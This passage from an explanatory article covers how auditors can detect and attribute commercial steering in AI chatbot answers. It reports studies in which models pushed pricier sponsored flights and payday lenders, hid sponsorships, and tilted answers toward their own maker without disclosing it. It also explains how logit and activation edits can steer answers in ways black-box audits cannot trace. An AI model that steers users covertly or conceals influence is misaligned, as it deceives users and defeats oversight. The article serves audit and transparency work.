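7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.2494) / 0.126² ≈ 236

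so about 240 answers per condition are enough. For a rise from 35% to 36%, it gives about 36,000. The shift is squared in the denominator, so detecting one half as large takes about four times as many answers.

Detecting the Alder's rise from 12% to 30% takes only about 77 answers per condition. But for the traveller who wants a bed by the airport, the same instruction raised the rate from 2% to 3%, and detecting that takes about 3,800 answers per condition. An auditor who collected 1,000 per condition would miss it about 70% of the time.

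Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the answers are independent of advertising. If the measured rate is 35%, a comparison of 1,000 answers with 1,000 others has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. An auditor who finds no difference can rule out a larger shift but not a 2-point one, which the operator of a chatbot with millions of users could sell for a good deal of money.

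The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Asking one question 240 times shows how the model answers that question but gives little evidence about how it answers others. An auditor who wants to know about travel advice in general needs to ask many different travel questions.

### Sponsored flights

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when the operator's interest conflicts with the user's. They gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant. In the system prompt, they asked each model to favour sponsoring airlines but left the decision to the model. The model could recommend either an unsponsored flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers drew the sponsors at random for each trial so that any existing bias toward particular airlines would cancel out. They ran 100 trials for each combination of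 model, reasoning setting and type of user.

Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended it more than half the time.

These figures are rates, whereas Qiu and Mei define influence as a shift. To get the shift, one would subtract how often each model recommends the expensive flight when nobody sponsors it. That baseline is probably close to zero when the flights are similar and one costs half as much, so the rate is a fair estimate of the shift here. An auditor comparing two similar hotels at similar prices couldn't assume a baseline near zero.

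The flight experiment also gives a reason to measure behaviour instead of reading instructions, because someone who read only the system prompt would have approved the assistant. In some settings, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even though that prompt told them to act only in the customer's interest.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in about 94% of trials when it reasoned first. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, but when models raised the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. In another test, the system prompt promoted payday lenders, and a user in financial trouble asked for advice. Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders at least 60%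 of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

An audit's result can depend heavily on who seems to be asking. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. In a test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, separated the effect of the user's wealth from that of the operator's commission. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% of the ticket price hardly changed the answers. Raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the recommendation rate from between 10% and 15% to around 90%. An auditor who simulated only poor travellers would have seen little of the influence.

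### Who reads the answers

Maier and colleagues reran the flight experiment on ten models with openly available weights and two older OpenAI models from the original study. The average rate of sponsored recommendations was 46.9% for the open-weight models and 53.0% for the OpenAI models, so the behaviour isn't confined to the models that Wu and colleagues chose.

The repetition also revealed a weakness in how researchers count recommendations. A program can search for "Alder", but deciding whether a paragraph recommends the hotel or only mentions it takes judgment. When there are thousands of answers, researchers usually give this job to another language model, called a judge. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three different judges, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge.

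Comparing two conditions removes part of this problem. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of the answers that recommend the Alder and wrongly counts 10% of the others. It will report these rates:

Without the sponsorship: 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.196

With the sponsorship: 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.34

The measured shift is 14.4 points instead of 18. If a judge like this makes errors at the same rates in both conditions, it makes a real shift look smaller but doesn't produce a shift where there is none.

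Sometimes, though, the errors depend on the condition. In their first attempt, Maier and colleagues accidentally let the judge read the model's reasoning as well as its reply. The reasoning repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, and the judge counted this as disclosing the sponsorship. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with about 70% in the corrected results. Words like these appear in the reasoning only when there is a sponsor, so this mistake could produce a difference between two conditions even if users saw identical replies. In another failed attempt, the judge ran out of space before it gave a verdict, and the rate of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7%.

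A user can defend against this kind of steering more easily than an auditor can measure it. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the user's message for the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open models and from 53.0% to zero on the OpenAI models. The sponsored flight was never the cheapest, so the instruction to choose by price worked against it. A similar request would probably help less with a quality such as quietness, which the model has to judge from descriptions.

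### Drug advertisements beside a medical question

A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November includes the baseline that the flight experiment lacks. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The patient details and treatment options were the same both ways. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of their answers without the advertisement and 47.6% with it (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*).

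The researchers analysed 258,559 answers, so chance can't plausibly explain an average shift of 12.6 points. But the effect varied widely between cases. In four of them, models went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it. If all 12 models had switched completely in 4 of 33 equally weighted cases, the average would have risen by 12 points even with no change in the others. An average shift of this size can therefore come from a complete switch on a few questions or a small shift on all of them.

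The options were often all medically appropriate, so a doctor checking the answers one by one would have found nothing wrong with them. The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. In a sample of free-text answers, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement. The evidence of influence came from comparing answers given with and without the advertisement.

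### A tilt towards the model's own maker

In the flight and drug studies, the researchers introduced the commercial factor themselves. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) varied which company the user mentioned to look for a bias that models already had.

In one test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their maker, than when it was another. OpenAI's GPT models did not favour OpenAI in this way, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against its maker, Google. Because a model might reasonably treat the question as being about the particular investment, the researchers also asked how likely any company was to reach human-level AI using language models, and named a company only as a tag on a quoted tweet. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still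 leaned towards Anthropic.

Another test found a tilt in answers that contained no recommendation. A user with an interesting job has an offer of a better-paid but duller one, and asks only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One well-known paper argues that employees can make a dull job more meaningful, which is a reason to accept the offer. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also favoured moving more when the offer was Anthropic's.

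Betley and colleagues then had coding agents choose the best of four answers to each question. The same model had written all four, but a file randomly attributed them to different models. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%, where chance would give 25%. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on general questions but not on the proofs. The agents also preferred the labels of more capable models, so they may partly have been judging quality.

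The models mostly didn't disclose the tilt, even in the reasoning text they produce before answering. On the bubble question, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said it had changed their estimate. On the job offer, most models mentioned a possible bias less than 1% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was an exception, raising a possible conflict of interest in 57.6% of its reasoning texts when the offer came from Anthropic. For most of the commercial models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning. When they examined the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 in a test about charitable donations, they found even less disclosure than in the summaries.

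To estimate how much influence goes undisclosed, Betley and colleagues treat the answers as a mixture. Some share b always gives the favoured result, and the rest behave as they would at baseline. For the Alder, this means

0.30 = b + (1 − b) × 0.12

so b = 0.18 / 0.88 ≈ 0.205, or 205 of 1,000 answers. (About 25 of these would have recommended the Alder anyway, which leaves the 180 extra recommendations.) If 50 of the 300 answers that recommend the Alder admit to the sponsorship, then at least 205 − 50 = 155 influenced answers do not. The calculation assumes that every admission came from an influenced answer, so it gives the model the benefit of the doubt.

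Comparing answers finds a bias that serves Anthropic's commercial interest, but it doesn't establish that anyone at Anthropic wanted it, because models can have brand preferences that nobody paid for.

### What readers and text classifiers miss

If people could recognise influence by reading an answer, an auditor would hardly need to compare answers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether they can, using 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each reader chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

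Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and which. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
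| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to conceal its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The instruction to conceal made the chatbot less persuasive, but the chatbot still raised sales of sponsored books well above the neutral chatbot's 26.8%. By the formula above, about 180 shoppers in each of those two groups would be enough to detect the difference, even though only 14.6% of the shoppers who used the concealing chatbot noticed any bias.

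In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, chatbots told to persuade wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and 29 more when they were also hiding their intent. They also raised doubts about the competing books. In the neutral condition, there was almost no difference in wording. An auditor can therefore look for unequal treatment as well as count recommendations, which helps detect influence on framing. But the experiment covered one shopping session and one cheap product, and people may become more suspicious of chatbots as they use them more.

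A label doesn't always help people notice ads in a chatbot's answers. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, had 179 people use a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Between 67% and 88% of each group shown ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of the people in the labelled groups said they hadn't noticed the "Sponsored" link. Participants also found answers with unlabelled ads more credible and helpful than answers without ads, so distrust would not have alerted them to the advertising.

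Software can spot some kinds of advertisement much better than people can. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) used about 45,000 answers from AI search engines. Language models had inserted an advertisement into roughly 14,000 of them. The researchers trained classifiers on part of this collection, then had language models write new advertisements in styles that varied in how openly they promoted the product and in whether they appealed to emotion or gave practical reasons.

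Covert advertisements that gave practical reasons were the hardest to find, especially when newer models wrote them. A random forest, a simple classifier that could run on a phone, found 91% of the advertisements in the original test but only 43% of these harder ones. The detection rate of a small neural network that compares pairs of sentences fell from 94% to 63%. The best classifier, which labels each token as part of an advertisement or not, still found 99%.

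About 31% of the answers in the original test contained an advertisement, and the best classifier wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the others. If only one answer in 1,000 contained an advertisement, the same classifier would find 99 of the 100 advertisements in 100,000 answers and raise about 200 false alarms, so about two thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

Detection may also be easier in this test than in real use. In Heineking and colleagues' data, one model usually wrote the advertisement and another system wrote the answer around it, so a classifier could partly be detecting a change of author. A model that favours the Alder from the start writes the whole answer itself. It may recommend the hotel in exactly the words it would have used without a sponsor, in which case no classifier could tell the sponsored answer from the unsponsored one.

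### What the auditor has to know in advance

The main objection to comparing answers is that the auditor has to guess what to vary. In the flight and drug experiments, the researchers knew what the sponsor was selling because they had added the sponsor themselves. Someone auditing a real assistant may not know whether to ask about hotels, loans or headache pills.

Not knowing the brand is the smaller part of this problem. If the auditor can switch the influence on and off, they can count every hotel named in one batch of answers. Testing 1,000 hotels at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms, so the auditor must apply a stricter standard to each. Dividing the 5% by 1,000 raises the 1.96 in the formula to about 4.06. The number of answers needed to detect a rise from 35% to 47.6% then roughly triples, from about 240 to about 720 per condition.

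Not knowing when the influence operates is much worse. It might appear only for wealthy travellers, only for trips to Portugal, or only after the user has mentioned a wedding anniversary, and each possibility needs its own set of answers. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) audited models with a hidden loyalty to one politician. Their audits found almost nothing unless the auditor knew whom the model favoured, and even then detection rates were low.

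The auditor also needs a version of the system without the influence. Mount Sinai's researchers could leave out the advertisement, but an outsider can't remove an operator's system prompt or undo a round of training. One possible substitute is the version of the model that a company offers to programmers through its programming interface (API). *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) compares answers to 117 real shopping questions across the ChatGPT and Gemini apps, their APIs and Google AI Overviews. It argues that audits should use the apps because consumers ask for recommendations there. An app can differ from its API in its instructions, search tools and model settings, so a difference between their answers doesn't necessarily come from commercial influence.

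Swapping names sometimes lets an auditor test a model without an uninfluenced version for comparison. The auditor could describe two hotels to the model, call the first the Alder and the second the Birch, and then exchange the names. If the model's preference moves with the name, the model favours that brand. The test detects a preference whatever its cause, so it can't distinguish a paid preference from an ordinary one.

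Comparing many answers usually can't settle whether influence caused a particular one, as Betley and colleagues say of their own method. It can give the probability that it did, which for the Alder is 180 in 300, or 60%. The answer is more definite when the baseline is close to zero. In the drug cases where models went from never choosing the advertised product to always choosing it, the advertisement caused practically every such choice.

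The Mount Sinai researchers also knew that the advertisement caused the shift, because it was the only thing they changed. An outsider who compares ChatGPT accounts with and without ads cannot be sure that the ads caused any difference, since the accounts may also differ in their search results or even in the model that serves them.

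## The view that only the whole running system reveals the source

Once the auditor has measured the Alder's extra 18 points, they still need to find out where the shift comes from. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) argues that answers alone cannot reveal this, however many the auditor collects. Users talk to a deployed system, and the model is only one part of it.

The other parts Camargo lists are mostly the routes described earlier, such as the system prompt, retrieved documents and activation edits, plus the sampler settings used to pick each token. The same model can therefore behave differently in two countries, on two subscription plans or in two consecutive weeks. An audit finding that "this model favours the Alder" may be due to a setting that the operator has since changed.

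The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments. Camargo says it offers no evidence that any major provider secretly steers answers in this way.

### Probability placement

Camargo's commercial example is "probability placement", in which an operator secretly shifts the probabilities of a general-purpose assistant in a sponsor's favour. In the token auction of Duetting and colleagues, advertisers also pay to shift probabilities, but they openly take part in producing advertising. With probability placement, the user believes the recommendation is the assistant's own judgment.

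The shift could make the model name the Alder more often, describe it with words like "reliable", or mention a rival's small rooms but not the Alder's. None of this requires a false statement or removes the rivals. If the operator banned the Birch outright, an auditor would soon notice its absence, but a fall from 20% to 15% still leaves the Birch in plenty of answers.

Camargo points to watermarking as proof that serving software can do this at scale. Some systems mark generated text by slightly favouring a pseudorandom set of tokens, which a detector can later recognise, with little loss of quality. Serving software could favour a sponsor's name in the same way.

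### The proof and its assumptions

For each possible next token w, the model computes a raw score called a logit, z(w), and converts the logits into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), summed over all tokens v

Before converting logits to probabilities, an operator can add λ·s(w) to the logit of each token w, where s(w) is how much to favour the token and λ sets the overall strength. The new probabilities are proportional to P(w)·exp(λ·s(w)), where P(w) is the token's original probability.

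Camargo proves that such an adjustment can turn P into any target distribution Q, as long as P gives some probability to every token that Q uses. The operator simply sets

s(w) = (1/λ) · log(Q(w) / P(w))

When λ·s(w) equals ln(Q(w)/P(w)), multiplying P(w) by exp(λ·s(w)) gives Q(w). Suppose the model is about to name a hotel and gives "Alder" a probability of 0.20, but the operator wants 0.30. Adding ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.405 to the Alder's logit and ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.134 to all the others raises its probability to exactly 0.30. A second operator could fine-tune a model until it gives 0.30 without any adjustment to the logits. The two systems produce the same answers equally often, so nobody who sees only the answers can tell them apart. Camargo calls this the inference attribution problem.

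The condition on P is easy to meet because the conversion formula never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. If Q gives a token zero probability, s(w) would have to be minus infinity. The paper's definition of s doesn't strictly allow this, but software can easily block a token.

A more serious limitation is that the proof covers one context at a time. A real assistant answers many different questions and writes hundreds of tokens in reply to each, so the operator needs the right s(w) at every step. The operator could get it by running the fine-tuned model alongside the original and copying its probabilities, but then they might as well use the fine-tuned model.

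A practical adjustment would be much simpler, which can leave a pattern. Adding 0.54 to the Alder's logit alone has the same effect as the two changes above. It multiplies the odds of "Alder" by about 1.7 whenever the model is about to name a hotel, so a probability of 20% becomes 30%, 2% becomes 3.4% and 50% becomes 63%. An auditor who found the same multiplier across many questions would have some reason to suspect a fixed addition to the logit.

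The proof also assumes that some set of weights produces Q exactly. Fine-tuning will usually only approximate Q, but that hardly helps the auditor, who would need tens of thousands of answers from each system to detect a one-point difference.

Camargo proves the result only for adjustments to logits. For prompts, retrieval and activation edits, Camargo assumes identical behaviour and says that the result "extends conceptually".

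### Three mechanisms with the same effect

Suppose the Alder normally appears in 20% of answers to some question, and an auditor suspects three mechanisms that could raise this to 30%. The operator may have added an instruction to the system prompt, edited the activations or fine-tuned the model. Suppose also that all three would produce the same distribution of answers. Before collecting any answers, the auditor gives the prompt a probability of 60%, the activation edit 10% and fine-tuning 30%.

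The auditor then collects 1,000 answers, and 300 recommend the Alder. Bayes' rule gives the new odds between the prompt and the edit:

P(prompt | answers) / P(edit | answers) = [P(prompt) / P(edit)] × [P(answers | prompt) / P(answers | edit)]

The last fraction is 1, because the answers are equally likely under either mechanism. The odds stay at 6 to 1, and no number of further answers would change them. The answers are equally likely under fine-tuning too, so the probabilities remain 60%, 10% and 30%.

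Yet these 1,000 answers are (0.3/0.2)³⁰⁰ × (0.7/0.8)⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 1.7 trillion times as likely at a rate of 30% as at the normal 20%, so the auditor can be practically certain that something has shifted the model. The auditor still knows no more about the cause than at the start, and the starting probabilities are little more than guesses because there are no documented cases to base them on.

The auditor can make progress only if the mechanisms behave differently on some questions, such as those for which the Alder is a poor choice. On such questions, a prompt instruction to favour the Alder "where suitable" might leave its recommendation rate at 2%, while an activation edit, which applies regardless of suitability, might raise it to 8%. Getting 8 recommendations in 100 answers would then be about 200 times as likely under the edit as under the instruction. That result would shift the odds from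 6 to 1 in favour of the prompt to about 33 to 1 in favour of the edit. But this depends on the auditor's guess about how each mechanism behaves, and an operator could produce the same 8% with a blunter instruction.

### What internal access adds

One objection is that this argument applies only to black-box auditors. Camargo agrees that open weights, token probabilities or auditable code can reduce the problem considerably.

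Suppose the operator lets the auditor read the system prompt, and it contains nothing about the Alder. The probability of an activation edit then rises from 10% to 25%, and that of fine-tuning from 30% to 75%. If the auditor also confirms that the operator is running the original weights, only the activation edit remains. Neither step involves interpreting the network. Interpretability may provide further evidence, since a recent theorem distinguishes activation edits from prompts by the internal states they can produce, and auditors can use model diffing to look for what fine-tuning changed.

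Internal access can also help with detection. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) compares two ways of testing whether a model's decisions depend on an attribute such as gender: changing the gender words in the prompt, which is the usual method, and steering the model's activations. On credit-scoring and judicial tasks, steering showed substantial bias in most models, while changing the words often suggested much less. Changing the words can miss bias because many other words also hint at gender, and no auditor can list them all.

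An auditor might likewise find that the model favours the Alder only when the user hints at being rich, without having to think of every possible hint. This would still be detection rather than attribution, because steering shows that the model's decision depends on a concept but not what caused that dependence.

### When the influence arrives with the input

Even complete access to the model's internals can miss an influence that acts before the model starts work. For retrieval, Qiu and Mei split the probability of a recommendation into two factors:

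P(x | u, q, s) = Σ P(x | u, D, q) · P(D | q, s), summed over the possible sets of documents D

Here q is the user's question, and s is the scoring rule that ranks documents and may take advertisers' bids into account. The first factor is the chance that the model recommends x after reading particular documents, and the second is the chance of retrieving those documents.

Suppose the model recommends the Alder 60% of the time when the retrieved documents include a glowing review of it, and 10% of the time otherwise. If the search returns the review for 20% of questions, the overall recommendation rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. If the chain pays for a better ranking and the search returns the review for 40% of questions, the rate rises to 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30.

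This is a fourth way to get from 20% to 30%, and it doesn't change how the model works. When the model reads the review, its activations are the same whether the review ranked first on merit or because the chain paid. A probe for praise of the Alder would correctly respond, because the review praises the Alder. The input is biased, but the bias is in the ranking scores, which the model never receives.

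An agent, meaning an assistant that carries out tasks by using tools, adds another stage:

P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | Xₜ, u, c) · P(Xₜ | c, t) · P(t | c, Tools, s), summed over tools t and the options Xₜ that each could return

The last factor is the choice of tool, and a payment that determines it can shut a competitor out entirely, as in the earlier example of the two booking services. A payment can also change the middle factor, which is how often the booking service lists the Alder. If the service lists the Alder in half of its results and the agent picks it from 40% of those lists, the Alder's rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If the chain pays the service to list it 75% of the time, the rate rises to 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. The company that runs the assistant may not know about the deal.

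Tools that return advertisements to agents already exist. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for them among public servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call outside tools. In November they reached 101,363 open servers and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%). Of these, 226 returned ads in response to test queries.

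Many of the tools adapted their ads to the user. Repeating a query returned nearly the same ads, while changing the topic or adding an intention to buy replaced many of them. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Because a tool's output goes to the model, the user sees a label only if the model passes it on. Operators also have a reason to omit labels, since Allouah and colleagues, whom Qiu and Mei cite, found that AI shopping agents penalise items marked "Sponsored".

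Most of the ads that Pouryousef and colleagues could trace to a server's operator were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission if the user buys something. These links don't necessarily change what the agent recommends. One server added them to results that it may have chosen on merit, and Qiu and Mei's definition doesn't count this as commercial influence if the same results would have appeared anyway. Only 197 ads, on nine servers, were sponsored items that the operator had added to the results, which could change which results the agent received and their order.

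The study also examined only the tools' output, so it doesn't show that any agent's recommendation changed. On the other hand, it counts only part of the market, because another 159,724 servers required credentials.

### Payment is a fact outside the network

Pouryousef and colleagues also tried to work out who had inserted each ad. They traced 54.4% of the 5,163 distinct ads to the server's operator and could not identify the inserter of 41.7%. They did not verify any payments. The code in an affiliate link identifies who would earn the commission but does not show whether anyone has paid it.

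More access to the model would not reveal whether a preference was paid for. Two operators could add "favour Alder hotels where suitable" to the same model's system prompt, one because it has a contract with the chain and the other because its head of travel likes the hotels. The prompts, weights, activations and answers would be the same, so an auditor could not tell the paid system from the unpaid one even with a complete measurement of the computation. The auditor could identify the mechanism (the instruction) and the beneficiary (Alder), but would have to look in the company's records to find the contract.

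The beneficiary may not be the one who pays. A booking site that earns a commission on Alder rooms might pay to promote them, and so might a tourist board. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, distinguishes the two. Its Article 26, reproduced in Prighter's *Advertising on online platforms*, requires platforms to identify both the person on whose behalf they present an ad and the person who paid for it.

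The system sometimes contains a clue, such as a field for bids in a ranking program or a mention of "Sponsoring Partners" in a prompt, as in the flight experiment. This suggests that influence is for sale, but the field could be empty and the partners could be part of a test. A contract is also not enough without the comparison of answers, because the chain may have paid for a promotion that had no effect.

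### What each remedy would prove

The simplest remedy is for the operator to log each answer's system prompt, retrieved documents and their ranking scores, tool calls, and any edits to the activations or logits. An auditor could then rerun the question many times with one item removed and see whether the Alder's rate fell. But the auditor has to trust the operator to keep the log honestly, as with the billing records of a neuron auction.

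Camargo therefore proposes that the operator commit to its settings in advance, using hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The system would issue a signed statement

R = Sign(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

containing hashes of the weights θ, the rules for editing activations and logits I, the sampler settings S and the serving code C, along with the time t. An auditor could check that the system in use today is the one that passed inspection last month. As written, the formula leaves out the system prompt and the search index, which are two of the easiest places to insert a sponsor, but a longer list later in the paper includes both.

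An operator's signature proves only what the operator declared. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by running the software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose hardware measures the code it loads and certifies the result to outsiders. Camargo stresses that this can prove which policy ran, but not that the policy is commercially fair.

*AEX* (2026) proposes something more modest, a signed record that ties a particular request to a particular response. The record would stop an operator from denying that its assistant recommended the Alder, but it would not show why the assistant did so.

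Cryptographers are also working on proofs that a given model produced a given answer. *Sable* (2026) includes a fingerprint of the weights, the sampling rules, the prompt and the answer in the statement to be proved. This would distinguish fairly well between the three mechanisms in the earlier example. The checker could read an instruction in the prompt, and an undeclared activation edit would make the proof fail. If fine-tuning had produced the preference for the Alder, the proof would still succeed, because it confirms which weights ran but not how they were trained.

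But operators usually want to keep their prompts secret. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for proofs that anyone can check on an ordinary computer while the system prompt, tool templates and reasoning stay hidden. A proof could then be valid even if the hidden text included an instruction to favour the Alder.

Computing time is another obstacle. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, a system called zkLLM can prove the output of models with up to 13 billion parameters, but each proof takes just under 15 minutes. A customer can use only one of the reviewed methods for checking which model is running without the provider's help. That method compares the service's answers with those from a reference copy of the weights, which the developers of closed models don't release.

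| Remedy | What it would prove in the hotel case | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the whole pipeline | Which instruction, page or tool the recommendation depended on | Whether the log is honest, and why an outside service listed the Alder |
| Signed request and response | That the assistant gave this answer to this question | How the answer came about |
| Attested software and settings | That the operator ran what it declared | Whether the declared settings favour a sponsor, and what happened on other companies' servers |
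| Proof of the computation | That these weights and this prompt produced the answer | Where the weights got a preference, and what a hidden prompt contains |
| Duty to disclose advertising | Who paid, if the company complies | Influence that the company hides or doesn't know about |

Pouryousef and colleagues suggest attaching a standard note to every paid item in an MCP tool result. The note would name the advertiser and state the commercial relationship, why the item was selected and where the link really leads. The user's app could display the note regardless of what the model wrote. The tool's operator would still have to fill it in truthfully, although the app could check the note against affiliate codes in the links.

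### What the law now requires

European law will soon open ChatGPT to some inspection. On 31 August, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that it was the first AI chatbot to be classed this way. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess systemic risks, undergo independent audits and publish a repository of its ads, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

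The repository will help with visible ads. Article 39 (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 39 DSA*) requires a searchable public record that keeps each ad until a year after it last appears. But OpenAI will compile the record, so an instruction hidden in a system prompt would appear there only if OpenAI listed it.

Access to data may be more useful. Vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and an auditor of hidden influence would want data such as ranking scores or logs. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) notes that safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets will apply. It is also unclear how far the rules reach beyond ChatGPT's search function. They more clearly cover a hotel recommendation based on a web search than one the model gives from its training alone.

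The duty in Article 26 to say who paid for an ad applies to online platforms, which are a different category from search engines. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also bans undisclosed paid promotion. As quoted in *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), it covers editorial content "where a trader has paid for the promotion without making that clear". An auditor relying on this rule would need evidence of payment and would have to argue that a chatbot's answer counts as editorial content in the media.

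Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but not what instructions the AI has. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which also disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent and instructions made it less persuasive. Article 5 of the Act bans manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only when they distort behaviour and cause harm as the law defines it. Camargo doubts that a slight shift in probabilities falls easily under this ban, since the effect on each user may be tiny even if the total effect is large.

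Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the commission's endorsement guidance calls for disclosure of commercial relationships that could affect how consumers judge a recommendation. In July, the commission proposed a policy specifically for AI systems. Under the proposal, as quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, companies that steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives" are likely to deceive users unless they give adequate disclaimers.

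The FTC's announcement focuses on ideological objectives. But National Law Review's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026) describes the concern as undisclosed objectives "including" ideological ones, which could also cover commercial ones. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that a company may avoid deception by truthfully disclosing that it prioritizes objectives users wouldn't expect.

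On this reasoning, undisclosed steering is deceptive whether or not anyone paid for it. If an operator promised independent answers but secretly favoured the Alder, a case against it might need proof of the steering but not of a contract with the hotel chain. The same could apply to an operator that secretly favoured its own booking site, where there would be no outside payment to find.

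## Whether activations can show steering while an answer is being written

If an operator secretly favours the Alder, the most direct evidence would be in the model's activations as it writes the recommendation. What an auditor could find there depends on how the model was influenced. An edit to the activations adds something to the computation that did not come from the text, whereas a system prompt or a doctored web page is text that the model processes like any other.

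### Edits that no prompt could produce

Activation steering puts a model into states that prompts cannot reach, as Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved. If an operator adds a vector to the residual stream, the result almost surely differs from the activations that any prompt would produce. ("Almost surely" is the mathematical term for "with probability 1".)

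A prompt is a finite string of tokens, so all possible prompts could go on one numbered list. At a chosen layer and token position, each prompt produces exactly one activation vector, so the vectors that prompts can produce could be listed too. The space around those vectors is continuous, and prompts don't cover all of it, which is what "non-surjective" means. To match a prompt, a steered vector would have to land exactly on one of the listed points.

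To show that it misses, take one prompt with steering and another without, and let

g(Θ) = ‖r̃(Θ) − r′(Θ)‖²

Θ is the model's weights, r̃ is the steered activation for one prompt, and r′ is the ordinary activation for the other. The double bars mean the length of a vector, so g is zero only if the two activations match. If a smooth enough function is not zero everywhere, the points where it is zero have no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. The probability that randomly chosen weights fall on those points is therefore zero, so Mishra and colleagues only had to find one set of weights for which the two activations differ. Because there are only countably many pairs of prompts, the probability of a match for any pair is also zero.

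The proof assumes that the functions inside the model are real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them near every point. GELU and tanh, two common choices, are real-analytic, but ReLU is not because it has a corner at zero. The proof also assumes that the developer started training from random weights and ran a finite number of training steps. For this part, Mishra and colleagues rely on an earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that such training keeps the activations of different prompts distinct.

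The steering vector can be random or the difference between the average activations of two groups of at least two texts each. The theorem would fail for groups of one, because adding the difference to the neutral text's activation would give exactly the promotional text's activation. An operator could also choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations almost surely won't match at the next.

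Mishra and colleagues also tested three open models. They used an algorithm that works backwards from activations to the prompt that produced them. It found no prompt that matched the steered activations, and even the closest candidates were far from matching. Prompts with many worked examples of the desired behaviour did not reproduce the steered activations either.

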